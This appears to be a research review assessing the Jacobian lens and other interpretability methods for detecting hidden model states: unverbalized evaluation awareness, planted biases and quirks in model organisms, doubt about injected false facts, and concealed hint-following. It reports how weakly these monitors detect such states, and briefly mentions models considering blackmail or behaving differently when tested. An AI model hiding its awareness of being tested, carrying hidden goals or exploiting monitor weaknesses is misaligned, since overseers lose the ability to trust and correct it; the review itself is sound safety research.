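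Three further checks didn't depend on the NLA's verdicts. Steering the model towards "test" raised the score on all six sets of evaluations, and steering it towards "ordinary conversation" lowered it. Rewriting evaluation prompts to look more like real use lowered the average score on all 11 sets tried, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. Finally, 12 of 16 evaluations scored higher than Anthropic's internal coding sessions, but only 10 scored higher than its internal chats. The average score therefore tends to move in the right direction, which makes it useful for comparing sets of prompts, but the score for a single conversation is much weaker evidence of whether the model suspects a test.

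### A model trained to mark suspected tests

A better label has to come from the model's behaviour in the conversation itself. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation. They first fine-tuned it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that does this, then on reasoning that another model had edited to remove any mention of tests or the sign. The result is a model organism, a model that researchers train to have some property so that they can study it.

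The sign seems to track the idea of being evaluated. When the system prompt told the model that it wasn't being evaluated, the sign appeared in less than 1% of answers on every set of prompts tested. On one set of harmful requests, telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the rate from 5.0% to 94.3%.

Donnelly and colleagues fitted the Jacobian lens on the original Qwen model, which hadn't learned what the sign means. They tried 22 scores based on the probability that the lens gave to groups of words about evaluation, words about deployment (ordinary use) and unrelated control words. They averaged each score over layers 24 to 58, a range they took from Anthropic's paper so that the labels couldn't influence the choice. Of the 11 text positions they tried, the best was just before the model began its reasoning. The table gives the AUCs at that position for Anthropic's two-word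 score and for the best of the 22, which subtracts a long list of deployment words from a long list of evaluation words.

| Prompts | Anthropic's score | Best of the 22 scores |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with cues that suggest a test) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with placeholders that suggest a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
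| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The median of 0.717 is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best of 22 scores using the same prompts they report it on. Their control for another method, linear probes, gives a rough idea of how much luck can contribute. They compared the probes with 12 neutral directions, choosing the layer for each in the same way. At this position, the neutral directions had a typical median AUC of 0.523 and a 95th percentile of 0.692, while the best probe reached only 0.661. The lens's best score is slightly above the neutral directions' 95th percentile, but the comparison isn't exact because the lens scores didn't involve choosing a layer.

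The BBH result is also less impressive than it looks, because the first word of the prompt predicts the sign better than the lens does. The prompts in that set begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

The sign is also an imperfect label, because it appeared mainly on prompts that looked like exam questions. Its rank correlation was 0.42 with the original model's written remarks that a prompt looked like a test question, but −0.09 with remarks that the user was trying to evaluate the model. The words "fictional" and "simulation" fit staged scenarios better than exam questions, so the 0.531 may underrate Anthropic's score for its intended purpose. This model can't be used to test this, because it used the sign in fewer than 1% of its answers to staged workplace scenarios, even when told that it was being evaluated.

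Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested is reliable. They consider their test setting easy because the model responds to obvious cues and has learned to signal its recognition with a token.

### Looking for doubt about false facts

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) used the lens to check a model trained to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. The model was Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag. On simple questions about facts from outside the training set, the fine-tuned model acted on the fact without citing the prompt in 86% of answers, up from 9% for the original model.

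The model might still have represented the false facts as false while answering as if they were true. To check, the researchers counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle-layer readouts while the model answered. The count was no higher for false facts in the tag than for true ones.

This empty result means little unless the method can detect doubt when it is present, and there was evidence that it could. The original model's count rose well above its usual level when the tag contained a false fact. The trained model had written the text being read, so the count didn't rise because the original model had written "that's false" itself. In models that had each learned a single false fact from documents alone, the count was high for other false facts but not for the one they had learned.

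The lens was fitted on the original model, so fine-tuning could have moved the doubt into a direction that the lens no longer reads. The same lens still detected doubt in the single-fact models, which makes this less likely, although those models were trained differently.

The trained model and the single-fact models had similarly low counts, but the trained model abandoned its claim more often when a user challenged it. The lens may have correctly shown that the model wasn't flagging the fact as false, but it didn't show how firmly the model held the belief.

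### A comparison with counting words

The first-word problem in BBH shows why a lens should have to beat a method that reads only the text. A commenter on Nanda's review of Anthropic's paper compared a published Jacobian lens for Qwen2.5-7B with a text-only method at detecting when a model silently followed a hint in its prompt. The commenter preregistered the test, fixing the criteria for success before seeing the results.

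The lens scored 0.746 on new data, apparently an AUC. A classifier that counted words in the text, giving more weight to rarer ones, scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so the test didn't show that the lens was better than counting words.

As a control, the commenter removed the hints from the prompts but kept the labels from the hinted versions. This left no hidden behaviour to find, and the lens scored 0.591. The commenter describes this score as chance-level and as evidence that the lens didn't produce false signs of concealment. However, the reported interval runs from 0.532 to 0.659, which excludes 0.5. Some questions may make a model more likely to follow a hint, and the lens's readouts could reflect the wording of those questions.

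The commenter also found that some signal remained after removing the model's written reasoning. The lens then scored 0.620, compared with 0.59 after removing random stretches of text of the same length. The difference is small, and 0.620 lies within the interval for prompts with no hint. A forum comment deserves less weight than a full paper, but few other tests of the lens have compared it so directly with the text.

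### Giving readouts to an automated auditor

Thousands of word lists are too many to read by hand, so another model may have to interpret them. Anthropic's researchers gave an investigator model six transcripts from Opus 4.6 and 18 claims about what Opus had been thinking. The investigator could query any position in a transcript and see the lens's top 25 tokens at one layer. Other investigators received NLA descriptions or sparse autoencoder features instead. A judge scored each assessment out of ten, half for the right answer and half for the evidence.

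The investigator did about as well with the lens as with the NLA on four of the six transcripts, and somewhat better overall with the lens than with the sparse autoencoder. The lens scored lower than the NLA on the two examples described earlier, the request for an odd number (4.5 points against 10.0) and the Russian reply to an English message (6.0 against 9.9).

The correct answers came from an earlier study that had used NLAs, so the test favours the NLA. One claim was that the model represented the user as Russian before it reached the word "vodka", the first cultural clue in the message. The lens showed nothing specifically Russian before that word, and the investigator rejected the claim and lost points. The investigator may have been right, since NLA descriptions often contain false details.

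The experiment also had no investigator that saw only the transcript. In one transcript, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the answer was 24 and then gave 48. An investigator could learn a lot about that case without any readout, so we can't tell how much the lens contributed.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, had firmer answers because they planted the behaviour themselves. They audited 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained to have one of three medical biases:

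- diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis
- choosing aggressive treatment for young patients
- choosing low doses for Asian patients

The auditor saw ten biased answers, could question the model, and could spend some of its 15 turns on an interpretability tool. A judge then compared the auditor's description of the bias with the true one.

Whether a tool helped depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens, sparse autoencoder features and a form of steering improved the results for the race bias, but steering made them worse for the age bias. Without any tool, the auditor tended to succeed more often when the models mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79).

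One pair of readouts shows how hard it is to judge whether a word list is informative. Two models with the race bias gave the same biased answer to the same question. One readout contained words for the patient's race as well as "minimal" and "minimizing", which point to the low-dose bias. The other contained only the words for race, which are relevant to the bias but might only repeat the input, since the question mentioned the patient's race.

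### When the training makes detection easier

The way researchers plant a behaviour can affect how easy it is to find, as with the models trained to keep a secret. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small OLMo and Gemma models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

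The researchers then compared each model's activations with those of the model it came from, and applied the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to the average difference. They scored each readout by the total probability of quirk-related words among the top 100. Scores varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed from one quirk to another. Shuffling the training data barely changed the scores, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain the gaps between methods.

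The noise floor was the score each model's words got against the other models' quirks, for example how many words from a submarine model would count as evidence of a preference for Italian food. Logit-lens scores were often below this floor, even though the readouts were compared with the original model. Someone auditing a newly trained commercial model may not have an original to compare it with.

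Quirks were generally harder to find when the researchers mixed the relevant data into a normal stage of training, or when a model learned the quirk from another model's ordinary answers. Both are probably closer to how a model would pick up an unwanted behaviour by accident. The words "reward" and "bias" may have appeared on every prompt because the training concentrated on one subject, which is a reason to be cautious about that result.

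Special training can also make a quirk harder to read. Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 of these models and found that the logit lens did better on those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge. Crude training can therefore damage whatever the lens relies on. Because special training can raise or lower the success rate, a rate from one model organism can't simply be adjusted to predict the rate on an ordinary model.

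### Accurate explanations of an untrained model

When no label is available, people tend to judge a readout by whether it makes sense. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, show that a related test can be misleading. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then wrote an explanation of what activated each feature. They scored each explanation by having a language model use it to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

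The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, and differed more in the smallest models. In a control where each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, scores fell to near chance.

A random network may score so well because it still receives the same vector every time a given word appears, so a feature can respond to "river" without the network having learned anything about rivers. The explanation "activates on the word river" is then accurate and passes the test. Features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range in later layers.

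The study is about sparse autoencoder features, but a token readout can also make sense simply because it reflects the text. For example, "leverage" and "scandal" fit the blackmail emails whether the model was considering blackmail or had only understood the emails.

### Suggesting explanations and confirming them

Nanda thinks the Jacobian lens is clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. His best example of generating a hypothesis is the prompt injection. He wouldn't have thought of that explanation from reading the transcript, but the lens showed the relevant words. He is also impressed by the case of the model with the hidden reward objective, which many researchers had taken a while to work out by other means. In both cases, the lens only had to suggest an idea that someone could then test in another way.

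He is more cautious about using the lens to monitor models for hidden deception, where he expects many false positives. If the lens showed signs that a model knew it was being tested but hadn't said so, he would think it moderately more likely that the model knew. That seems about right for a method whose best AUC ranged from 0.516 to 0.821 across Donnelly and colleagues' four sets of prompts.

Anthropic's researchers suggest that the lens can serve as a "screening tool for trained-in misalignment". Their best evidence is that the suspicious words appeared on ordinary prompts where the models' answers showed no sign of misalignment, and were absent or almost absent from the comparison models. The lens also takes little enough compute to run on many prompts. They don't claim it would catch every case, and they acknowledge that some readouts make no sense to them and that they haven't measured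 how often this happens.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because a screening test doesn't have to confirm anything. A hospital can use a cheap test to decide who needs a better one, but it has to know how often the cheap test misses a disease and how often it flags healthy people. Anthropic's two case studies had only one clean comparison model each, which is too few to estimate how often the lens would flag an ordinary model.
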